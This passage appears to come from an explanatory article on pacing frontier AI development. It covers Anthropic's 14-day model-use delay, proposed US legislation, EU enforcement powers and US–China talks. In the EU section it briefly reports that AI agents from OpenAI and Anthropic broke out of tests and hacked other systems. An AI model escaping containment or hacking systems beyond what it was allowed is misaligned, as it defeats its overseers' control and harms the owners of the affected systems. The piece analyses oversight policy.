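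Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The law that Amodei proposes would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that restricting AI's use in research slows the loop more than postponing a training run does.

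Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is so exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The legal penalties for misleading investors make it likely that the delay is real, but they don't give anyone the power to extend it.

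In February, Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement that called the company unsafe (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). There is a case for dropping such commitments, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a promise that a company can withdraw whenever it likes gives its rivals little reason to slow down too.

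Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors, work inside their companies. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish banks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that mandatory risk reports would have much effect, because a company could write them to satisfy the law without changing what it does.

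### What governments have done

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants American law to provide that force. Under his proposal, the government could block the release, internal use or even training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Congress has made little progress on AI laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may try to pass one, but the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligence.

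According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after AI agents from both companies had broken out of tests and hacked other systems. In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

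That would be about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, which is fairly quick for a regulator but slow compared with the pace of AI development. Some lawyers also think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest inside the companies' laboratories, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Keeping a model off the European market wouldn't stop its maker from using it to build the next one.

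The United States and China are talking, but they haven't agreed to slow down. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. That month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

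A hotline could help prevent an accidental war, and Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents. But a hotline doesn't limit anyone's research, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

How much this matters depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so domestic rules might provide much of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which the United States probably can't get without China's cooperation. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would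 resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.
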